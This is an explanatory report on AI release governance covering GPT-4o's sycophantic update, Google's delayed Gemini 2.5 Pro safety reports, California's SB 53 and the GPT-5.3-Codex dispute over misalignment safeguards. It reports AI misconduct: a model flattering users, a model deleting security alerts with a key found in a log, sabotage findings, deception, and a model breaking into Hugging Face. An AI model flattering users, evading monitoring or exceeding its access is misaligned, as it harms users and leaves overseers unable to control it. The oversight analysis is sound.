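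The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that by April 26, the day after the rollout finished, Altman had admitted the model "glazes too much," slang for excessive flattery, and had promised a fix. Dated messages from the testers and executives could show whether he or anyone else with authority over the launch knew about the flattery beforehand.

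The rollback also fixed less than OpenAI's account suggests. The company said the restored version gave "more balanced responses." But Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, as Engadget reported. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that one of those updates was GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. GG was already in use when Adam Raine died, two weeks before HH came out.

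Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, company officials said in internal meetings that its potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

Because the review was voluntary, OpenAI could decide which questions to answer. Its head of model behavior, Joanne Jang, took some questions from the public on Reddit, but nobody there could demand documents. State attorneys general have that power, and 42 of them served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). They asked for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. If OpenAI kept the Slack messages and the launch approval, investigators may be able to learn who knew what in April 2025.

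### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its May account, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behavior explicitly before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
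- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- let some users try certain models in an optional "alpha" phase;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI set no deadlines for its fixes. According to Georgetown Law, by late July the company had not published technical details of the fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

OpenAI has partly kept its promise to communicate better. In June 2025, its *Model Release Notes* disclosed that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The next day's notes on a voice update listed known limitations, including unintended sounds that resembled advertisements. OpenAI has since announced changes as small as a reduction in teaser-style phrases. But its notes on four updates to its Instant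 models between February and May 2026 list no limitations. In January 2026 it also reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought before answering, cutting one setting by mistake, and reported the change in an entry dated February 4. The notes do not mention an alpha phase, which OpenAI had promised only "in some cases."

There is better evidence that OpenAI now tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to do well on one measure without improving as much in other respects, which is roughly what had happened with the thumbs-up ratings.

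Some outside evidence also favors GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

Tests for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, took longer. OpenAI had admitted in May that its research on the subject was not yet part of its launch process, and it released GPT-5 in August without a dedicated test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on new tests run later, the August version scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for responding to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, where higher is better. An updated version, deployed on October 3, scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI built these tests from cases that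 its models had handled badly, so the scores do not represent ordinary conversations, but the low ones show that it had released another default model with a serious weakness it had no test to detect.

By November OpenAI had added both tests to its pre-launch reviews. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse on them than the October version but better than the August one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would keep investigating. A slight decline does not necessarily justify blocking a launch, but the company did not say how low a score would have blocked this one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests could have stopped the release.

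Stronger evidence that bad behavior can block a release came in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests, introduced after the Hugging Face incident, that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception, which also fits its May 2025 promise.

The promise to give hands-on testers more weight is the hardest to check, because testers' objections and the company's replies usually stay internal. Commercial pressure against heeding those objections has continued. The Times reported that in October 2025 Turley told employees the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not show whether testers' impressions now carry more weight, because that model also scored poorly on formal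 tests. The April 2025 update had done well on formal tests, and only the testers' impressions counted against launching it.

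## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the safety report that came after release

OpenAI explained its April 2025 update voluntarily, whereas Google had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its most powerful models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without publishing any. A six-page report followed three weeks later, and fuller ones over the next two months or so.

### What Google had promised

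In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, including one to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). A model was in scope if it was more powerful overall than anything already released. The reports were to cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

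Google made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates them to May 21, 2024, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to "provide public transparency" about how they did so, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics took part. Because of the words "if at all," a company could keep the last promise without any outside testing, as long as it said so publicly.

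The Seoul text lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. They should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home government, which for Google is the United States.

Neither document sets a deadline, so Google could argue that a report three weeks or three months after launch was soon enough. The White House text offers some support for a stricter reading, because it states that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and they cannot learn these from a report that does not exist yet. It also calls for the results of the tests the company used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment. A company that ran such tests before launch would already have the results, although it might need time to write them up and remove anything dangerous.

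### A release and four accounts of the testing

Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins." Within days, Transformer pointed out that the announcement never mentioned safety, and argued that Google's own claims placed the model under the White House commitments.

Google could have disputed this, because whether Gemini was more powerful "overall" was a matter of judgement. In Google's own results, Gemini beat rival models on graduate-level science questions but scored 63.8 percent on a software engineering test, against 70.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's public response was that it was keeping its commitments, and it did not rely on this argument.

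It described the model's testing in four stages:

| Date in 2025 | Time since release | What Google provided | What it disclosed about outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | 22 days | Six-page model card | Nothing |
| April 28 | 34 days | 17-page model card | That it used outside testers, without naming them |
| June | Almost 3 months | Technical report on the model family | Methods and general findings, again without names |
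| August 29 | 157 days | Statements to the press | Some names, and when the UK government's testers received the model |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes a review by the company's own staff. Evaluators from outside the development team ran some of the tests, and an internal Responsibility and Safety Council decided whether to release the model. Google reported five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It said the new model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many requests and sometimes sounded "preachy." Google gave no results on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, but promised to report on them soon.

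Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager." He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or that it might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels," at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. By May 9, when it updated the longer card again, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of these levels but had crossed an early-warning threshold for one of them. A model that reached that level could help attackers cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might do so within months, so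 it began testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

In the longer card, Google said that external testers had helped assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it reported only its internal results.

Google announced the model's general availability in June in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, which referred readers to a technical report for more detail. According to the report, Google had paid independent groups to test the model for several weeks using their own methods. The testers could turn down the safety filters but could not examine the model's inner workings. In one exercise, experts in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers planning a mission. They found some of Gemini's answers detailed and accurate, but too general to let a malicious person carry out the plan.

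These groups mainly tested a version dated May 6, six weeks after the first release, and did not test the final version. The outside tests that Google described in June therefore came too late to inform the March release decision.

### Google's defence

Google maintained throughout that it had tested the model before anyone outside the company could use it. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Gemini had undergone "pre-release testing," including assurance evaluations, which are done by staff outside the development team. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted the statement a week later and noted that the "forthcoming" model card had still not appeared. When the card came out, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate."

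According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on April 3 that the company had not yet published a model card because the release was "experimental." Google would let a limited group use the model, improve it based on their feedback, and then publish a model card at the full launch. By mid-April Google was calling the model a "preview," and it planned to publish a detailed report only once per model family.

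This defence has some force. Tests protect the public whether or not the company has written them up. Google replaced the March version within six weeks, so a thorough report on it would soon have been out of date. Google also eventually published an unfavourable finding about hacking that it could have withheld, and it missed no deadline in either set of commitments.

But outsiders had to take Google's word for when it ran the tests. In the first model card, Google wrote that it had run its evaluations "prior to release." The corresponding sentence in the May version drops those words, though this may only be an editing change. In that version, Google also wrote that its tests of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It did not give dates for the tests on Gemini 2.5 itself.

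Google's executives may therefore have based their approval of the March release partly on an older model's results. The company's framework allows some reliance on older results because it sets the warning thresholds well below the critical levels. However, the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists tests under the framework among the evaluations. A dated internal record of the decision would show which results the safety council had seen, but Google has not published one.

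### Whether a preview counts as a release

Google opened the model to all its free users days after the launch, before Doshi described a limited trial. TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. "We want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap," Google explained on X.

Under the White House commitments, a "public release" triggers the duty to report, with no exception for previews. The public had access to the model by early April. The Seoul commitments leave Google more room because they refer to "deploying" a model without defining the term. A company could say in good faith that it has not deployed a product it considers unfinished.

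Calling a model experimental usefully warns users that it may change or fail, but the danger to other people depends on who can use the model and what it can do. A brief warning might have been enough if Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro only to a few hundred volunteers. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack can use a preview as easily as a finished product. If the label were enough to postpone a report, a company could avoid reporting indefinitely by never removing the label.

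Google's conduct suggests it could have reported on a preview promptly. By May 9, it had updated the model card to cover the version dated May 6. It repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and, for most other severe risks, reasoned from the March version's results. A similar provisional report in March, corrected later, would have dealt with the problem of a changing model.

The activist group PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, proposed a simpler rule in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), under which a model counts as deployed once it is publicly accessible. This rule would close the gap that Google used, but it would not cover models that only employees or selected customers can use.

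### The lawmakers' letter

On June 30, PauseAI supporters protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Two months later, the group's British branch published an open letter from 60 members of the UK Parliament. The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public," according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). They complained that Google had released the model without its safety information and had then published a minimal model card with no substantive detail about external evaluations. Google had also refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute,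 which tests advanced models, had taken part. The signatories rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse.

The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed when the public can use it, commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

The Seoul text best supports the complaint about outside testers, because Google had promised to explain their involvement and had avoided direct questions about it. The complaint about delay is weaker because the text sets no deadline. By August, the charge that Google had given no detail about external evaluations fit the first model card better than the technical report, although Google had still not named the testers.

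Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers," and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception." The company also told TIME that the outside experts included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had given the model to UK AISI only after the March 25 release.

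Around the time of the letter and the press questions, Google gave an answer it had not given in April. That answer undercut the reassurance, because a check that starts after release cannot influence the decision to release. Google faced no formal penalty. The signatories were legislators, but they wrote as individuals about a voluntary promise, and no British law required the report.

Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

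### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model," since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks.

This fits the White House commitments, which cover only models that advance the frontier. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to block a release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were serious enough to block one.

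Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not published a safety report for it by late August, according to TIME. The magazine did not report any reason from the company. Customers can debate whether OpenAI's exemption was sound or Google's label was fair, but they had no comparable argument from xAI to examine.

Some companies published reports that year, but late or with little detail. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for Deep Research, a research tool it launched in February, the same time Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's.

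### What a late report can do

A late report can still help people who haven't chosen a model or who are deciding whether to use their current one for more sensitive work. For example, a hospital that tried Gemini in March might reasonably wait for the June report before connecting the model to patient records.

The report also helps outsiders check Google's testing. Google released the code for one set of its hacking tests, so other researchers could run them on different models. In May it corrected its results on AI research tasks after recalculating them with a method from the evaluator METR. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures help outsiders notice when a company is not following its own rules. They also cite evidence that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so even a late report may improve testing if staff know it is coming.

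A company's safety claims are harder to check if it changes its measurements. In April Google reported that the March version was 12.6 percent better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at following instructions safely. In May it reported a 4.3 percent improvement for the same version, explaining that it had revised its evaluations and that the two sets of results were not comparable. Google may have reported both figures honestly, but readers cannot use one to check the other.

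A serious enough safety finding can justify withdrawing a model after release. Google runs Gemini on its own servers and could have withdrawn it, much as OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Meta could not do the same with Llama 4, because people can download the model and keep their own copies. A report published after the release of a downloadable model may warn users, but it cannot lead to a full recall.

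A safety report published after launch cannot give people the chance to object beforehand. If a security researcher had read about the cyber warning on March 24, they could have urged Google to strengthen its safeguards before release or to release the model to fewer users. By April 28, the same advice would have meant taking a popular product away from millions of people, which is much harder to ask of a company.

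Google published its first results on dangerous capabilities 34 days after releasing the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the next version is dated eight days after that. For about four-fifths of the time that the March version was the newest, Google had published no such results for it.

### Reporting by 2026

The White House never created a way to monitor whether companies kept their 2023 promises. Researchers who scored the signatories found that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon did best, with at least 60 percent each. Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 scored zero. Because the overall scores cover many promises, a company can do well and still publish a safety report weeks late.

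The leading companies' practices have improved in some respects since Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish scores on certain tests of software engineering and AI research as standard practice when they release a frontier model. These scores indicate how far a model could automate building its successors, although the strongest models may soon do too well on the tests for the scores to be informative.

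Anthropic went further with Mythos by disclosing detailed benchmark results and a significant leap in the model's hacking abilities before releasing it. People outside the company could therefore learn of the danger while Anthropic still had a release decision to make, whereas Google's users learned of Gemini's cyber warning a month after they got the model. But Anthropic's staff had already used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, so a report published before public release can still come late for internal deployment.

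OpenAI had published a same-day safety report for GPT-5 in August 2025, and in November 2026 it disclosed its unfavorable findings about GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google now discusses safety when it presents a new model. On its page for Gemini 4 Argon, released in 2026, Google DeepMind says it monitors the model's written reasoning and actions and stops the model when necessary. It also describes defences against misuse and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This is more than Google offered when it announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, but readers need test results to judge how well the safeguards work. Google also no longer has full discretion over when to publish those results, because new laws require some developers to report on a model when they deploy it.

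## GPT-5.3-Codex and the legal force of a company's own safety rules

In March 2025, Google had no legal deadline for its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such a report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The law also requires them to follow their own safety frameworks. Five weeks after it took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own rules.

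### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is narrower than the proposals California considered in 2024, which included mandatory third-party audits and a "kill switch," according to the law firm Kilpatrick (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year's bill as too burdensome and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), so the families suing over GPT-4o could not have based their claims on it.

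The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. This definition excludes harm that a chatbot does to vulnerable users one at a time.

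A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the company sets capability thresholds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards.

It must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law has no general exception for previews such as Google's. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption is unlikely to cover a product open to the general public.

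To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger a public report. Large developers send summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every quarter or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only outside a test and only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could therefore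 break into another company's computers without triggering a report. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring for such conduct during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and the company may not punish them for it. This provision does not protect people who go to a newspaper, as OpenAI staff did over GPT-4o's testing. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and generally share complaints with officers and directors quarterly.

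SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The law does not define how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a missing safeguard is one violation or several.

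SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power under the law to delay a launch, and a company can publish its transparency report at the moment the model goes on sale. The law also does not require a company to record why it decided to release the model. The closest requirement is that a company must keep for five years whatever it redacts from its published documents.

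### The accusation against OpenAI

OpenAI met the reporting deadline for GPT-5.3-Codex by publishing the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on February 5, the day the model launched. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but it chose to be cautious because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks and it could not rule the capability out. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

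OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes the danger that a malicious user might direct a model like this to attack someone from the danger that the model might be misaligned and cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI described extensive safeguards against malicious users, including trained refusals, automated monitoring and identity checks for people who often used the model's riskier hacking abilities, but the dispute was about misalignment.

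Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards its framework required at the High level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the case could become the first test of SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance." It argued that the safeguards apply only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

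The framework defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack, without a person directing it. This includes tricking people into helping where necessary.

### The disputed wording

The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 deals with the question in four places:

| Place in the framework | Wording | Which reading it favors |
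|---|---|---|
| Safeguards listed for High cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment," for "large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's, because it sets no condition about autonomy |
| Risks listed for High cyber capability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," a model that can bypass controls could undermine OpenAI's management of all other risks | OpenAI's, because it ties the danger to autonomy |
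| Entry on long-range autonomy in a separate table | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Either, depending on whether the entry covers every High model or only autonomous ones |
| Appendix on misaligned models | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has minimized the risk | The Midas Project's, because OpenAI would have to support the claim with tests |

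The text better supports The Midas Project's reading. The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" when describing the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading also makes the separate requirement for misalignment safeguards in cybersecurity partly redundant if an autonomous model at the High level in any category already needs a misalignment report.

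OpenAI can reasonably argue from the safeguards' purpose, which is to stop a model from escaping its controls and acting on its own. A model that cannot sustain a long plan poses less of that danger. The entry on long-range autonomy also makes more sense if it covers only models with that ability. Otherwise, every model that OpenAI rated High for biology would have needed a misalignment report too.

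*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, is useful because its author had no stake in the later dispute. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualified this with "probably." Its author thus read the framework much as the Midas Project later did, though with some doubt.

OpenAI conceded in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High cyber rating alone required the safeguards. It said it had "recently realized" this and would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

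The requirement depends on large-scale use inside the company, not on sales to the public. OpenAI did not disclose how many of its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex, but it said it monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. Its reported defence was not based on the scale of that use.

The system card also shows that at least one safeguard fell short. OpenAI monitored internal use asynchronously, reviewing a model's actions after they happened. The company acknowledged that this could not prevent harm as a safeguards report for internal deployment would require. It could have relied on another claim in the appendix, such as the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have needed evidence for that claim.

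### Who has to show that the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. It told Nolan that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

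The best outside evidence in OpenAI's favor came from Irregular, a security company that tested a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model did not complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often found a plausible way in, but lost track of the attack over several stages and failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

Other results in the system card suggest the opposite. OpenAI wrote that the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." In one of them, the model triggered security alerts, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts and finish the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research found low rates of deception but much stronger sabotage skills than in earlier models. It warned that this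 could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do, which is the type of argument OpenAI made about autonomy.

None of this establishes that GPT-5.3-Codex met the framework's definition, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage. The question remains open, so the outcome depends on who has to decide it.

The framework's appendix requires OpenAI to "establish" a claim such as lack of autonomy, and it lists as evidence evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Expert judgment and proxy tests are a weak substitute for those evaluations. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy.

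In court, the Attorney General, as plaintiff, would have to prove that OpenAI had failed to comply with its framework. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer only in retaliation cases. If a judge adopted the Midas Project's reading, the state could win by showing that OpenAI had used the model on a large scale without adequate safeguards or adequate proof that it lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, using tests that OpenAI says do not yet exist in robust form. The lack of robust tests would therefore count against OpenAI on the first reading and against the state on the second.

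SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI could use that exception if the state challenged its claim of compliance. The exception does not cover breaking the framework itself, though a judge could consider an honest misreading when setting the penalty.

### What the Attorney General has done

In February 2026 the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

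Bonta has pursued OpenAI over other events. In September he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and around the start of October he served the company with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions compliance with "California laws" but not SB 53 or the February complaint.

When Bonta sued on November 16, he relied on laws older than SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also mentions no claim under SB 53. By early December 2026, nobody had reported an SB 53 penalty against any company or a lawsuit seeking one.

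The lack of a case does not clear OpenAI. Bonta's office may have investigated the complaint confidentially, or decided that an ambiguous rule and a model that had caused no known harm made a poor first case. An investigation could still settle some of the facts, because OpenAI promises in its framework to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Those records should show whether anyone considered the misalignment requirement before launch, and whether the company adopted its narrow reading before or after it noticed the problem.

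### The rules in Europe and New York

The European Union requires more explanation from developers than California does, though most of it goes to regulators. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

A company that follows the Code's safety chapter sends a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time it puts one of the most capable models on the market. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. The company must explain in the report why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced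 the decision.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute raised similar questions. A regulator with such a report would not have to infer OpenAI's reasoning from a note in a system card. The public would learn less than the regulator, because companies do not have to publish the full report. Like SB 53, the EU rules do not require approval before release.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

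New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) compared the two in October 2025, when the New York bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. That version would have banned companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Companies will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any release in 2026.

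### Rules that companies write for themselves

One advantage of making a company's own framework binding is that legislators do not have to set technical standards that may be out of date within a year. Another is that a judge can compare what the company did with what it promised. Because of SB 53, a disagreement over one column of a table became a possible violation of state law, whereas the Midas Project could otherwise only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word.

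But SB 53 sets few requirements for what a framework must contain. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. This rewards vague drafting, because OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by naming a specific safeguard for a specific risk level. It would be much harder to show that a rival had broken a promise to take only "appropriate measures."

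OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level, which covers the most dangerous models, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 text does not describe these safeguards, so OpenAI could end the halt by writing the standard itself. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, although critics quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the models involved in the July break-in had already qualified.

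A company can also leave a condition hard to measure. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from its main list of tracked risks to a list of research topics. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected at the time that autonomy was emerging rapidly and belonged on the main list. Ten months later OpenAI still had no firm threshold for long-range autonomy, even though on the company's reading an important safeguard depended on one.

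A company can also easily change its rules before a launch. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. As written, the law would let a company drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. In the meantime, the company could not claim to be following the old version, because that would be a misleading statement. OpenAI could have lawfully made its clarification in January, but it would have had to publish a reason, which outsiders could have judged separately from the launch.

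Amending a safety rule to fit a finished model defeats the rule's purpose. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as a process in which an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyzes and evaluates the risks. A company that rewrites its criteria after seeing test results can approve almost any model. But companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a rule, such as discovering that a test measures the wrong thing, so a ban on changes would also keep bad rules in place.

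At OpenAI, the executives who approve releases also control the rules. Under the 2025 framework, they appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. Changes to the framework go through the same process, although the board can reverse a decision. If OpenAI lowers safeguards in response to a rival's release, however, the framework requires it to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

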